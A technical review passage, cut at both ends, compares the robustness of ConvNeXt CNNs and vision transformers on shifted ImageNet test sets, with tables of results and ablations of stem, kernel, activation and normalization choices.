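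In the first stage, ResNet-50's bottleneck narrows 256 channels to 64, whereas ConvNeXt's inverted bottleneck widens 96 channels to 384. The depthwise layer was at first in the wide middle of the block, where a 7×7 kernel would need 49 × 384 = 18,816 weights. Moving it to the start of the block, where a transformer has its attention layer, cut that to 49 × 96 = 4,704. The move alone lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, partly because it reduced the network's computation, and enlarging the kernel to 7×7 recovered the loss. Kernels of 9×9 and 11×11 did not improve clean accuracy further.

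Switching to GELU did not change clean accuracy. Removing all but one activation from each block raised accuracy by 0.7 points without adding computation. Removing two of the three normalization layers and switching the remaining one to layer normalization together added about 0.2 points. Layer normalization lowers accuracy in an ordinary ResNet, but the modified network trained with it without difficulty.

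Finally, Liu and colleagues changed where the network reduces spatial resolution. A ResNet does this inside the first block of each stage. They moved it into a separate 2×2 convolution with a stride of 2 between stages, similar to Swin's separate downsampling layer. Training diverged until they added layer normalization wherever the resolution changes, after which accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

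A ConvNeXt block consists of a 7×7 depthwise convolution, a layer normalization, a 1×1 convolution that quadruples the channels, a GELU, and a 1×1 convolution that restores the original number. As in a ResNet, the block adds its input to the result. The depthwise convolution has only about 6% of the block's convolution weights in the first stage, whereas the 3×3 convolution in a ResNet-50 block has more than half.

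The training recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.8 points between the original ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, and the architecture for the other 3.1. The contribution of each architectural change is less certain because it depends on the changes made before it and on the size of the network. When Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with ResNet-200 and Swin-B, which need about 15 billion operations, the inverted bottleneck added 0.8 points instead of 0.1, and accuracy stopped improving with kernel size at 5×5. The end result was similar, with 83.6% for the modernized CNN and 83.5% for Swin-B.

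"A ConvNet for the 2020s" also tests the ConvNeXt block in the layout of a plain ViT, which keeps a 14×14 grid throughout. At three sizes, the CNN's accuracy was within 0.2 points of the ViT's (79.7% against 79.8% for the smallest pair). A 7×7 depthwise convolution can therefore replace attention with almost no effect on clean accuracy, even though it covers only part of the image at a time.

### ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT on shifted images

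Liu and colleagues tested ConvNeXt on the shifted test sets without extra training or special modules. They compared it with Swin and with RVT, a transformer designed for robustness. All the models in this table were trained only on ImageNet, with 224×224-pixel images.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
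| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.1 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 62.0 | 21.6 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| RVT-S | 81.9 | 49.4 | 25.7 | 47.7 | 34.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 53.2 | 24.2 | 47.2 | 33.8 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 54.4 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
| RVT-B | 82.6 | 46.8 | 28.5 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 46.8 | 36.7 | 51.3 | 38.2 |

ConvNeXt beats the Swin model of the same size on every test. Its higher clean accuracy does not explain this, because ConvNeXt-T also beats Swin-B on corruptions, renditions and sketches, despite being 1.3 points less accurate on ordinary photographs and needing less than a third of the computation. Swin-B keeps a large lead only on ImageNet-A, where scores rise steeply with a model's general accuracy.

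ConvNeXt compares less favourably with RVT. Liu and colleagues write that ConvNeXt, especially in its larger versions, outperforms robust transformers on several benchmarks, and ConvNeXt-B does beat RVT-B on ImageNet-A, renditions and sketches and tie with it on mCE. But RVT-S beats ConvNeXt-T on all four shifted sets, despite slightly lower clean accuracy. RVT also did better at both sizes on ImageNet-C̄, a second set of artificial corruptions, where the error was 37.5 for RVT-S and 40.0 for ConvNeXt-T.

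Comparing ConvNeXt-T with the ResNet-50 row overstates the effect of the ConvNeXt design because that ResNet-50 was trained with the old recipe. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with DeiT's recipe, and it scored 39.2% on ImageNet-R and 27.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. So the recipe explains about three of the 11 points between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet-R, and nearly four of the ten on ImageNet-Sketch. The architecture probably explains most of the rest, though DeiT's recipe and ConvNeXt's are not identical.

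Wang and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T themselves, which allows a comparison with DeiT-S:

| Test | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean (%) | 82.1 | 81.4 | 79.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (%) | 18.9 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| ImageNet-C (error score, lower is better) | 41.6 | 48.4 | 42.8 |
| ImageNet-R (%) | 47.2 | 41.3 | 41.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (%) | 33.9 | 29.3 | 29.1 |

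Wang and colleagues' ImageNet-C scores for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T are both 78% of the mCE that Liu and colleagues report (53.2 and 62.0, respectively). The matching ratios are further evidence that Wang and colleagues averaged plain error rates, so the two studies' results probably differ only in scale.

Swin-T is a weak baseline for robustness. It is 1.6 points more accurate than DeiT-S on clean images but clearly worse on corrupted ones, and it has no real advantage on the other shifted sets. ConvNeXt-T beats DeiT-S by about five points on renditions and sketches, but by only 1.2 points on corruptions, where it starts with 2.3 points more clean accuracy. If the ImageNet-C scores are plain error rates, corruption adds 23.7 points to ConvNeXt-T's error, 22.6 to DeiT-S's and 29.8 to Swin-T's. By that measure, ConvNeXt-T roughly matches DeiT-S on corruptions. Both transformers use self-attention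 in every block, so most of the difference between them must come from something other than the presence of attention.

### Larger models with more pre-training

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared larger models, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The CNNs were three ConvNeXts and six BiT models, and the transformers were two ViTs and two Swins. The researchers used published weights and kept each model's own training recipe, because they thought that matching the recipes, as Bai and colleagues had done, would weaken either the CNNs or the transformers.

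| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152×4 | 936 | 78.2 | 47.6 | 35.1 | 30.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5 | 62.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.0 | 43.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3 | 64.6 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8 | 64.2 | 48.9 | 59.5 |
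| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 86.6 | 66.0 | 52.7 | 61.1 |

ConvNeXt-B scores higher than Swin-B on all three shifted sets. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are close, with Swin-L ahead on ImageNet-A. ConvNeXt-L also scores higher than ViT-L/16 with two thirds as many parameters. Older CNNs do much worse. BiT-R152×4 has more than ten times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-B but scores 15 points lower on ImageNet-R, so earlier studies that used BiT to represent CNNs compared transformers with a weak CNN.

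The ViT-B/16 row is weak evidence. Its clean accuracy is 78.0%, while DeiT-B, a network of the same size, reaches 81.8% after training on ImageNet alone. The ViT-B/16 weights were probably poor, and a better-trained version would presumably come much closer to ConvNeXt-B.

Combining these figures with those of Liu and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much the extra data contributes. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k, rather than training on ImageNet alone, raises ConvNeXt-B's score on renditions by 11 points, from 51.3% to 62.5%, and Swin-B's by 13, from 46.6% to 59.6%. On sketches, ConvNeXt-B gains 10 points and Swin-B gains 13. Pre-training also shrinks ConvNeXt-B's lead over Swin-B, from 4.7 points to 2.8 on renditions and from 5.8 to 3.6 on sketches. The two studies may have prepared the test images slightly differently, but the extra data matters more than the choice between these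 two architectures.

### Shortcuts, confidence and the verdict of no clear winner

Pinto and colleagues concluded that there is "no clear winner" between ConvNeXt and vision transformers. ConvNeXt would have come out ahead if they had compared only accuracy on shifted images, but they also examined which features the models rely on and how reliable the models' confidence is.

One experiment paired a handwritten digit with a colour photograph. A zero always appeared next to a car and a one next to a truck, so a model could learn the task from either half. When the researchers scrambled the photographs at test time, every model kept at least 95.7% accuracy. When they scrambled the digits, every model fell to between 48% and 53%, about chance. Like the CNNs, the transformers had learned to use only the simpler half, the digit, so attention did not protect them from this shortcut.

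Replacing an image's background with one from a different category, instead of one from the same category, lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 3.6 points for the ConvNeXts and 4.0 to 4.5 points for the transformers. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, ViT-L/16 scored 47.2%, the ConvNeXts 31% to 37%, ViT-B/16 31%, and the Swins 27% and 30%. These scores vary more among the transformers than between a typical transformer and a typical ConvNeXt.

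Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. A model that is 90% confident on every image and right on 80% of them has an ECE of 10 points.

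| ECE (points, lower is better) | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 2.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 7.6 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 10.3 | 8.7 | 10.7 |

Among Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L and ViT-L/16, Swin-L is the worst calibrated on clean images and the best on all four shifted sets. ViT-L/16 is the best on clean images and the worst on the shifted sets, and ConvNeXt-L falls in between every time. Choosing among the three by calibration on clean images alone would therefore select the worst-calibrated model for shifted images. The pattern is less consistent among the smaller models, where ConvNeXt-B is better calibrated than Swin-B on two shifted sets and worse on the other two.

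A well-calibrated classifier isn't necessarily useful. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a model that always predicts "negative" with 70% confidence on a test with 70 negative and 30 positive cases. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. They also measured whether models were less confident when they were wrong, on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is random and a negative score means the model was more confident in its mistakes than in its correct predictions. On clean images, ViT-L/16 scored highest with 76, just ahead of ConvNeXt-XL with 74. On ImageNet-R, every model except Swin-L had a negative score.

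The negative scores on ImageNet-R are hard to reconcile with the low expected calibration error (ECE) on the same images. A low ECE implies that accuracy rises with confidence, unless the model is about equally confident on all images, so correct answers should get higher confidence on average. Either the confidences hardly varied or something went wrong in the measurement, so these results need an independent check.

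Pinto and colleagues also explain why earlier work had found a large gap between convolutional networks and transformers in detecting unfamiliar objects. In this test, a model must separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-O, which contains images outside ImageNet's categories. The usual score, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. BiT-R50×1 scored 23.3 and ViT-L/16 scored 64.6. When Pinto and colleagues balanced the groups, the scores rose to 60.1 and 88.9. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the groups' relative sizes, was 90.0 for ConvNeXt-XL and 90.6 for ViT-L/16.

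Using published weights allows a fair comparison of the models available for download in 2022. The comparison cannot isolate the cause of ConvNeXt's success, because ConvNeXt differs from BiT in both training recipe and architecture. Pinto and colleagues suggest that components borrowed from transformers, such as GELU and layer normalization, may have closed the gap, but they call this speculation.

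### A newer test with generated images

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) again found a transformer ahead of ConvNeXt in *CNS-Bench*. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate pictures of 100 ImageNet categories under 14 shifts, with eight styles (such as cartoon, tattoo and plush toy) and six kinds of bad weather. Small add-on weights for each category and shift let them increase the effect gradually, so the same scene could go from light snow to snow that buries the objects. The benchmark's 192,168 images cover the unshifted scenes and five levels of severity.

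Generated images can fail in ways that photographs do not. For example, a strong shift can turn the object into something else. Dünkel and colleagues removed such images with an automatic filter that compared each picture with its description and its unshifted version. They report that, in a user study, about 1% of the remaining images did not show the intended category. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the generated images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than ten points, so the images share something with real renditions.

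The main score is Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative corruption error. A low error on unshifted images does not by itself improve this score. The models below have similar numbers of parameters, and all were trained on ImageNet with labels.

| Model | Type | Relative corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | State-space model | 0.574 |
| DeiT-3 | Transformer, newer recipe | 0.610 |
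| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 0.790 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, older recipe | 0.926 |

ConvNeXt loses more accuracy than DeiT-3 on shifted images, although it is more accurate on unshifted ones. DeiT-3 and ViT-B/16 share an architecture and differ only in training, yet their scores are 0.316 apart, more than four times the 0.076 between ConvNeXt and DeiT-3. A transformer can therefore score above or below ConvNeXt depending on its training. The study did not include a ConvNeXt training recipe developed as carefully as DeiT-3's, so we don't know whether one would remove ConvNeXt's deficit.

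Pre-training had a similarly large effect. With the same ViT-B/16 architecture, supervised pre-training on ImageNet-21k lowered the error from 0.926 to 0.722. Self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, did about as well or better using only ImageNet photographs, with errors from 0.636 to 0.732. Dünkel and colleagues did not report the same experiment with a CNN, so we can't tell from their results whether ConvNeXt would benefit as much.

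The ranking also depended on the type and strength of the shift. ViT-B/16 did better than the other architectures on a mild painting style and worse on a strong one. ConvNeXt's failures on paintings increased suddenly at one level of severity, while DeiT-3's increased gradually. Averaged over all 14 shifts, however, the gap between ConvNeXt and DeiT-3 did not grow as the shifts became stronger.

### Training on hundreds of millions of images

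Training on datasets far larger than ImageNet-21k has not clearly reopened the gap, although direct comparisons are scarce. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared ConvNeXt-B with a ViT-B, each in a supervised version trained on labelled images and a CLIP version trained to match images with their captions. Both CLIP models used the same 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. On ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet photographs with features such as an unusual pose or background, the two architectures made similar mistakes when trained the same way. The CLIP models had lower error ratios than the supervised ones, so the training method made more difference than the architecture.

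The ImageNet-X result is limited because its error ratio compares a model's error on a factor such as unusual poses with its own overall error, so a model can have a low ratio and still make many mistakes. The photographs also come from ImageNet itself, so they are a much milder test than sketches or fog. The supervised ViT-B in that study was a DeiT-3, which did better than ConvNeXt on the generated images of CNS-Bench. The two results are compatible if ConvNeXt's disadvantage appears mainly under changes of style and weather.

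*DINOv3* (2025) presents a family of self-supervised image models trained at a still larger scale. The largest, a ViT with seven billion parameters, learned from about 1.7 billion images, and smaller models then learned to reproduce its output. Four of these smaller models are ConvNeXts, with 29 to 198 million parameters. At every size, they scored higher than ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet-21k's labels, both on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The comparison holds the architecture constant, so it isolates the effect of training, but it does not show how the ConvNeXts compare with the smaller ViTs.

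The DINOv3 students also weaken the argument that Bai and colleagues based on a ResNet-50's failure to gain robustness from a DeiT-S teacher through distillation. A ConvNeXt can evidently gain robustness from a transformer when the teacher is strong and the images are varied, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the images.

Studies from 2026 on more specialized images suggest that differences in training often cause contradictory results. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a microscopy study, warns that comparisons which ignore pre-training can favour CNNs for the wrong reason, because ViTs trained from scratch on small datasets often do badly. The method of adapting a model to its new task also matters. In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026),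 a ConvNeXt-T with ordinary ImageNet weights outlined aircraft better than one with DINOv3 weights when the weights were frozen. After full fine-tuning, the DINOv3 version did better, scoring 84.5 against 82.9 in mask average precision, which measures how well the predicted outlines fit the objects.

Even when both models use DINOv3 weights, the larger transformer does not always perform better. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) used DINOv3 models to find changes between satellite images taken at different times. A ConvNeXt-L with 198 million parameters reached an overlap score of 0.852 (1 is a perfect match), against 0.833 for a ViT with 840 million parameters pre-trained on the same 1.7 billion web images. A smaller ViT pre-trained on satellite images scored 0.830. Satellite images look very different from web photographs, but the models were fine-tuned for the task, so the result measures transfer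 to a new task and is only indirect evidence about robustness.

In the driving study *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a ViT that steered from camera images scored 57.2% under unfamiliar conditions, against 40.4% for a CNN of the same size, with neither using a pre-trained feature extractor. Adding features from large pre-trained models raised the ViT's score to between 84.0% and 88.5%, a gain of 27 to 31 points, well above the 17-point gap between the two architectures. The CNN was a small driving network rather than a ConvNeXt, so its lower score may be due as much to its old design as to convolution.

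## Which parts borrowed from transformers help a CNN on shifted images?

ConvNeXt borrows about ten features from transformers, and Liu and colleagues measured its robustness only after adding all of them. Wang and colleagues tested some of these features on shifted images. They gave ordinary CNNs a transformer's patchify stem, larger kernels, and fewer activation and normalization layers, first one at a time and then together. The networks with all these changes match or beat DeiT-S on four shifted test sets but do clearly worse on ImageNet-A. The patchify stem helps most on corrupted and stylized images but lowers clean accuracy. Removing activation and normalization layers helps most on renditions and sketches, and usually raises clean accuracy slightly.

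### Four blocks and one recipe

Wang and colleagues replaced the bottleneck block of a ResNet with four alternatives. Each contains one 3×3 depthwise convolution and two 1×1 convolutions, which change the number of channels. Only the order differs:

- ResNet-DW narrows the channels, filters them, then widens them again.
- Inverted widens the channels fourfold, filters them, then narrows them.
- Up-Inverted filters first, then widens and narrows, as ConvNeXt does.
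- Down-Inverted widens and narrows first, then filters.

Depthwise convolutions save computation, which the researchers used to widen the networks. They raised the channel numbers of the four stages from 64, 128, 256 and 512 to 96, 192, 384 and 768, and adjusted the number of blocks in the third stage until each network needed about as much computation as DeiT-S. They then trained every network of this size with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe. Because the CNNs shared a recipe, training can't explain the differences among them. But the recipe was designed for DeiT-S, so it may put the CNNs at a disadvantage in that comparison.

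| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (error score, lower is better) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| Inverted | 80.0 | 10.8 | 47.7 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| Up-Inverted | 79.7 | 12.9 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| Down-Inverted | 79.6 | 12.1 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 29.5 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |

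Before any further changes, the CNNs roughly match DeiT-S on renditions and sketches, and Up-Inverted beats it on both. DeiT-S does better on corrupted images, where its error is 4.9 to 7.3 points lower, and on stylized images, where its accuracy is 3.3 to 5.6 points higher.

### Large patches at the start of the network

Wang and colleagues tried patchify stems with patches of 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16 pixels, and also a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image in steps. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) had recommended a similar stem for ViTs because it makes them train faster and lets them use either AdamW or SGD without a large loss of accuracy. The results for ResNet-DW were:

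| Stem | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (error score) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet stem | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 29.1 |
| 4×4 patches | 79.6 | 11.4 | 51.2 | 28.3 |
| 8×8 patches | 79.9 | 12.7 | 47.6 | 30.1 |
| 16×16 patches | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| Convolutional stem | 79.6 | 16.2 | 48.4 | 30.2 |

With 16×16 patches, ResNet-DW closes most of the gap to DeiT-S on corrupted images and passes it on stylized ones. The other three blocks behave similarly, with ImageNet-C error falling by 4.0 to 5.2 points. Their clean accuracy also falls, by 1.6 to 2.1 points, so the gains on shifted images can't come from a better classifier overall. The 4×4 patches that ConvNeXt uses slightly worsen the ImageNet-C score in three of the four blocks and slightly improve it in Down-Inverted.

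Replacing the stem also changes the rest of the network. A ResNet's first three stages normally work on 56×56, 28×28 and 14×14 grids. A 16×16 patch stem goes straight to 14×14, so Wang and colleagues removed the later downsampling that would have shrunk the grid too far, and added blocks to the third stage to keep the computation constant. The first three stages then all work on a 14×14 grid, where a 3×3 kernel covers much more of the image than it does on the larger grids.

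The convolutional stem also reduces the image to 14×14, so comparing it with 16×16 patches helps separate the effect of low resolution from that of the patches themselves. On Stylized-ImageNet, it scores within 0.8 points of 16×16 patches in all four blocks. On ImageNet-C, it lowers the error by 1.7 points in ResNet-DW and 1.5 in Inverted, but not at all in the other two. So the gain on stylized images probably comes from working at low resolution early on, while most of the gain on corruptions depends on the patches themselves. Wang and colleagues do not draw this distinction and conclude more generally that the convolutional stem is less helpful for robustness.

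Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, offer a mathematical reason why a large stem kernel might help against random noise, one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. If independent noise of variance σ² affects every pixel, the output of a linear filter has variance σ² times the sum of its squared weights. A filter that averages k×k pixels has k² weights of 1/k² each, so that sum is

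k² × (1/k²)² = 1/k²

A 4×4 average cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, and a 16×16 average cuts it to a sixteenth. Kim and colleagues prove that the noise energy shrinks at least this fast, up to a constant factor, for any stem filter that mostly passes slow variations across the image. A learned filter that responds to fine edges doesn't meet this condition. The proof also covers only noise, so it cannot explain gains on paintings or drawings.

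The experimental evidence for larger patches is weaker than the proof. The experiment tested 1,174 published models on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise and measured robustness by how many places each model rose or fell in the ranking. A ViT-B with 16×16 patches rose 375 places and one with 32×32 patches rose 506. But the accuracy of the first fell from 79.2% to 62.2%, and that of the second from 74.9% to 58.4%, so both lost about 17 points and the model with smaller patches remained more accurate. Among ViT-B models with the same ImageNet-21k pre-training, the loss grew with patch size, from 12.3 points with 8-pixel patches to 13.3 with 16-pixel patches and 15.4 with 32-pixel patches.

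Kim and colleagues' controlled experiments are more convincing. They trained ResNet-50 on five small datasets and found that larger stem kernels gave higher accuracy on noisy images. Replacing the stem's max pooling with average pooling also raised accuracy on noisy test images for all five datasets, with gains from 0.7 points on bird photographs to 15.8 points on aircraft photographs. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, which noise tends to push upwards, whereas averaging cancels some of the noise. A patchify stem also removes the max pooling, but it replaces the 7×7 kernel with a smaller 4×4 one. These two changes might offset each other, which would fit the lack of any clear gain in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

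In transformers, larger patches are not always better. Wang and colleagues tested patches only up to 16×16. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs with 32×32 patches beat those with 16×16 patches on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, but not on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A. They suggest that larger patches preserve more of an object's shape, which agrees with the large gains on Stylized-ImageNet, which also removes the original texture.

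*Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021), which introduced the RVT models, instead favours convolutional stems. Replacing the linear patch projection in the tiny version of DeiT with a convolutional one raised its accuracy on clean images and under FGSM, an attack that changes the image in a single step. Attacks and corruptions are different tests, although the study reports that its robustness benchmarks mostly agreed. RVT-S, which has a convolutional stem, beat ConvNeXt-T on all four shifted sets in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a network can be robust to corruptions without a patchify stem. For CNNs trained against attacks, *Robust Principles* (2023) also favours a convolutional stem, though it compared that stem only with 4×4 patches.

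### One activation per block, in the right place

Wang and colleagues removed two of the three activations from each block and tried every position for the remaining one. The table gives clean accuracy. The words in brackets describe the number of channels after each of the block's three convolutions.

| Block | Activation after the first convolution only (%) | After the second only (%) | After the third only (%) | After all three (%) |
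|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW (narrow, narrow, wide) | 74.8 | 73.2 | 79.4 | 79.7 |
| Inverted (wide, wide, narrow) | 80.7 | 80.3 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| Up-Inverted (narrow, wide, narrow) | 67.8 | 80.1 | 68.7 | 79.7 |
| Down-Inverted (wide, narrow, narrow) | 80.7 | 70.1 | 68.8 | 79.6 |

Wang and colleagues recommend putting the activation after the convolution that increases the number of channels, but they don't explain why this works. The likely reason is that linear layers with no activation between them are equivalent to a single linear layer. In the first stage of Up-Inverted, for example, one 1×1 convolution widens 96 channels to 384 and the next narrows them back to 96. If the only activation comes before both, their combined effect is a single 96×96 matrix, so one 1×1 convolution could replace them. Batch normalization does not change this, because once trained it only rescales and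 shifts each channel. The wide layer then adds parameters and computation with almost no benefit.

When the activation sits between the two 1×1 convolutions, it acts on 384 values per position, so the narrowing convolution can combine 384 non-linear features. A transformer's two-layer network has the same arrangement. ReLU also replaces negative values with zero, which probably loses less information in a layer with four times as many channels.

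The Inverted block helps test this explanation because it has two wide positions, only one of which directly follows the widening convolution. Both work, with 80.7% and 80.3%, so the number of channels the activation acts on is probably what matters. All 12 results fit this, with the five wide positions giving 79.4% to 80.7% and the seven narrow ones 67.8% to 74.8%.

A badly placed activation lowers accuracy on both clean and shifted images. In Up-Inverted, keeping only the first activation raises the ImageNet-C error from 47.9 to 65.0. In the best position, a single activation improves ImageNet-R accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the block. The effect on corrupted images is smaller and less consistent, ranging from a 2.4-point improvement in Down-Inverted to a slight decline in ResNet-DW.

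The position of the normalization layer matters much less. With the best single activation in place, Wang and colleagues tried a single normalization layer in each possible position, and clean accuracy stayed between 79.3% and 80.8%. They recommend keeping the one after the first convolution. For three of the four blocks, removing the other two adds little robustness beyond the gain from removing activations. In Inverted, for example, ImageNet-C error rises from 46.4 to 47.0 and ImageNet-R accuracy from 45.3% to 45.8%. The practical benefit is up to 23% faster training.

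Up-Inverted, the block ConvNeXt uses, is the exception. Using one normalization layer instead of three lowers its ImageNet-C error from 47.3 to 45.0 and raises its accuracy by three points on both renditions and sketches. But its results for the other two positions of that layer are identical to two rows for the Inverted block in all five columns. This is almost certainly a copying error, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the layer's position matters in this block.

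### Putting the changes together

The combined networks, which Wang and colleagues call Robust-ResNets, use 16×16 patches, one activation and one normalization per block, and an 11×11 depthwise kernel. The Inverted version has a 7×7 kernel because training became unstable with a larger one.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (error score) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
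|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ResNet-DW | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |
| Robust-ResNet-Inverted | 79.0 | 19.5 | 42.1 | 45.9 | 32.8 |
| Robust-ResNet-Up-Inverted | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| Robust-ResNet-Down-Inverted | 79.9 | 19.3 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 32.8 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |

All four CNNs beat DeiT-S on these four shifted sets, three of them despite lower clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained each CNN three times from different random starting points, and accuracy varied by at most 0.6 points between runs. The leads over DeiT-S are far larger than that on stylized images (at least 3.0 points), renditions (3.9) and sketches (3.5), but only 0.9 to 1.6 points on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. DeiT-S was not part of the repeated runs, so its variation is unknown, and it is safer to say that the CNNs match it on corruptions.

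Wang and colleagues also trained versions that leave out one change at a time. The results for Up-Inverted are:

| Up-Inverted with | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (error score) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the changes | 79.7 | 12.9 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| All three | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| All except the patch stem | 81.4 | 15.8 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 33.8 |
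| All except the larger kernel | 79.1 | 18.6 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 33.8 |
| All except fewer layers | 78.0 | 17.2 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 31.2 |

The version without the patch stem is arguably the most useful. It almost equals DeiT-S on corrupted and stylized images, beats it by 6.4 points on renditions and 4.7 on sketches, and is 1.6 points more accurate on ordinary photographs. It needs slightly more computation, 4.9 billion operations against 4.6 billion. So this block doesn't need large patches to nearly match or beat DeiT-S on these four test sets. Adding them improves results by a further 2.0 points on ImageNet-C and 4.4 on Stylized-ImageNet but lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points.

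Combining the changes doesn't always improve robustness. The Inverted network is slightly better on all four shifted sets when it keeps its three activation and normalization layers (an ImageNet-C error of 41.1 instead of 42.1). Down-Inverted is better on three of the four without the larger kernel, with an error of 40.7 instead of 41.6. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they weaken Wang and colleagues' claim that the designs work even better together.

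They also tried structural re-parameterization, in which a block has extra parallel branches during training that merge into a single convolution afterwards, so the finished network needs no extra computation. With this change, Down-Inverted reached an ImageNet-C error of 38.1, the lowest of any network at this size, and 49.0% on ImageNet-R. The other three blocks changed much less, and Up-Inverted got slightly worse on corruptions.

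### Larger networks, distillation and ImageNet-A

The comparison between architectures is less controlled at the scale of DeiT-B, the larger DeiT, because Wang and colleagues trained their larger CNNs with ConvNeXt-B's recipe instead of DeiT's. They report that DeiT's recipe did not improve results significantly.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (error score) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
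|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200 | 81.7 | 13.8 | 42.2 | 45.1 | 34.5 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 19.6 | 37.9 | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Robust-ResNet-DW-B | 80.5 | 19.2 | 38.8 | 46.6 | 34.2 |
| Robust-ResNet-Inverted-B | 81.6 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 36.7 |
| Robust-ResNet-Up-Inverted-B | 81.9 | 23.1 | 35.1 | 50.5 | 37.1 |
| Robust-ResNet-Down-Inverted-B | 81.3 | 22.2 | 35.6 | 49.7 | 37.8 |

The three networks with inverted bottlenecks beat DeiT-B on every shifted set. The version with the old bottleneck does slightly worse than DeiT-B on corrupted and stylized images, so the inverted bottleneck seems to matter too at this size. The inverted bottleneck made little difference among the small networks with all three changes.

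Wang and colleagues also repeated Bai and colleagues' distillation test, with DeiT-S as the teacher. The four baseline CNNs again scored well below DeiT-S on corrupted and stylized images, and the four Robust-ResNets beat it. But the Robust-ResNets had already beaten DeiT-S without a teacher, and learning from one changed their scores on shifted images by at most 1.5 points. The test therefore confirms that robustness depends on the student's architecture, and shows that a CNN's architecture can provide it without attention. It does not show that the new designs help a CNN learn robustness from a teacher.

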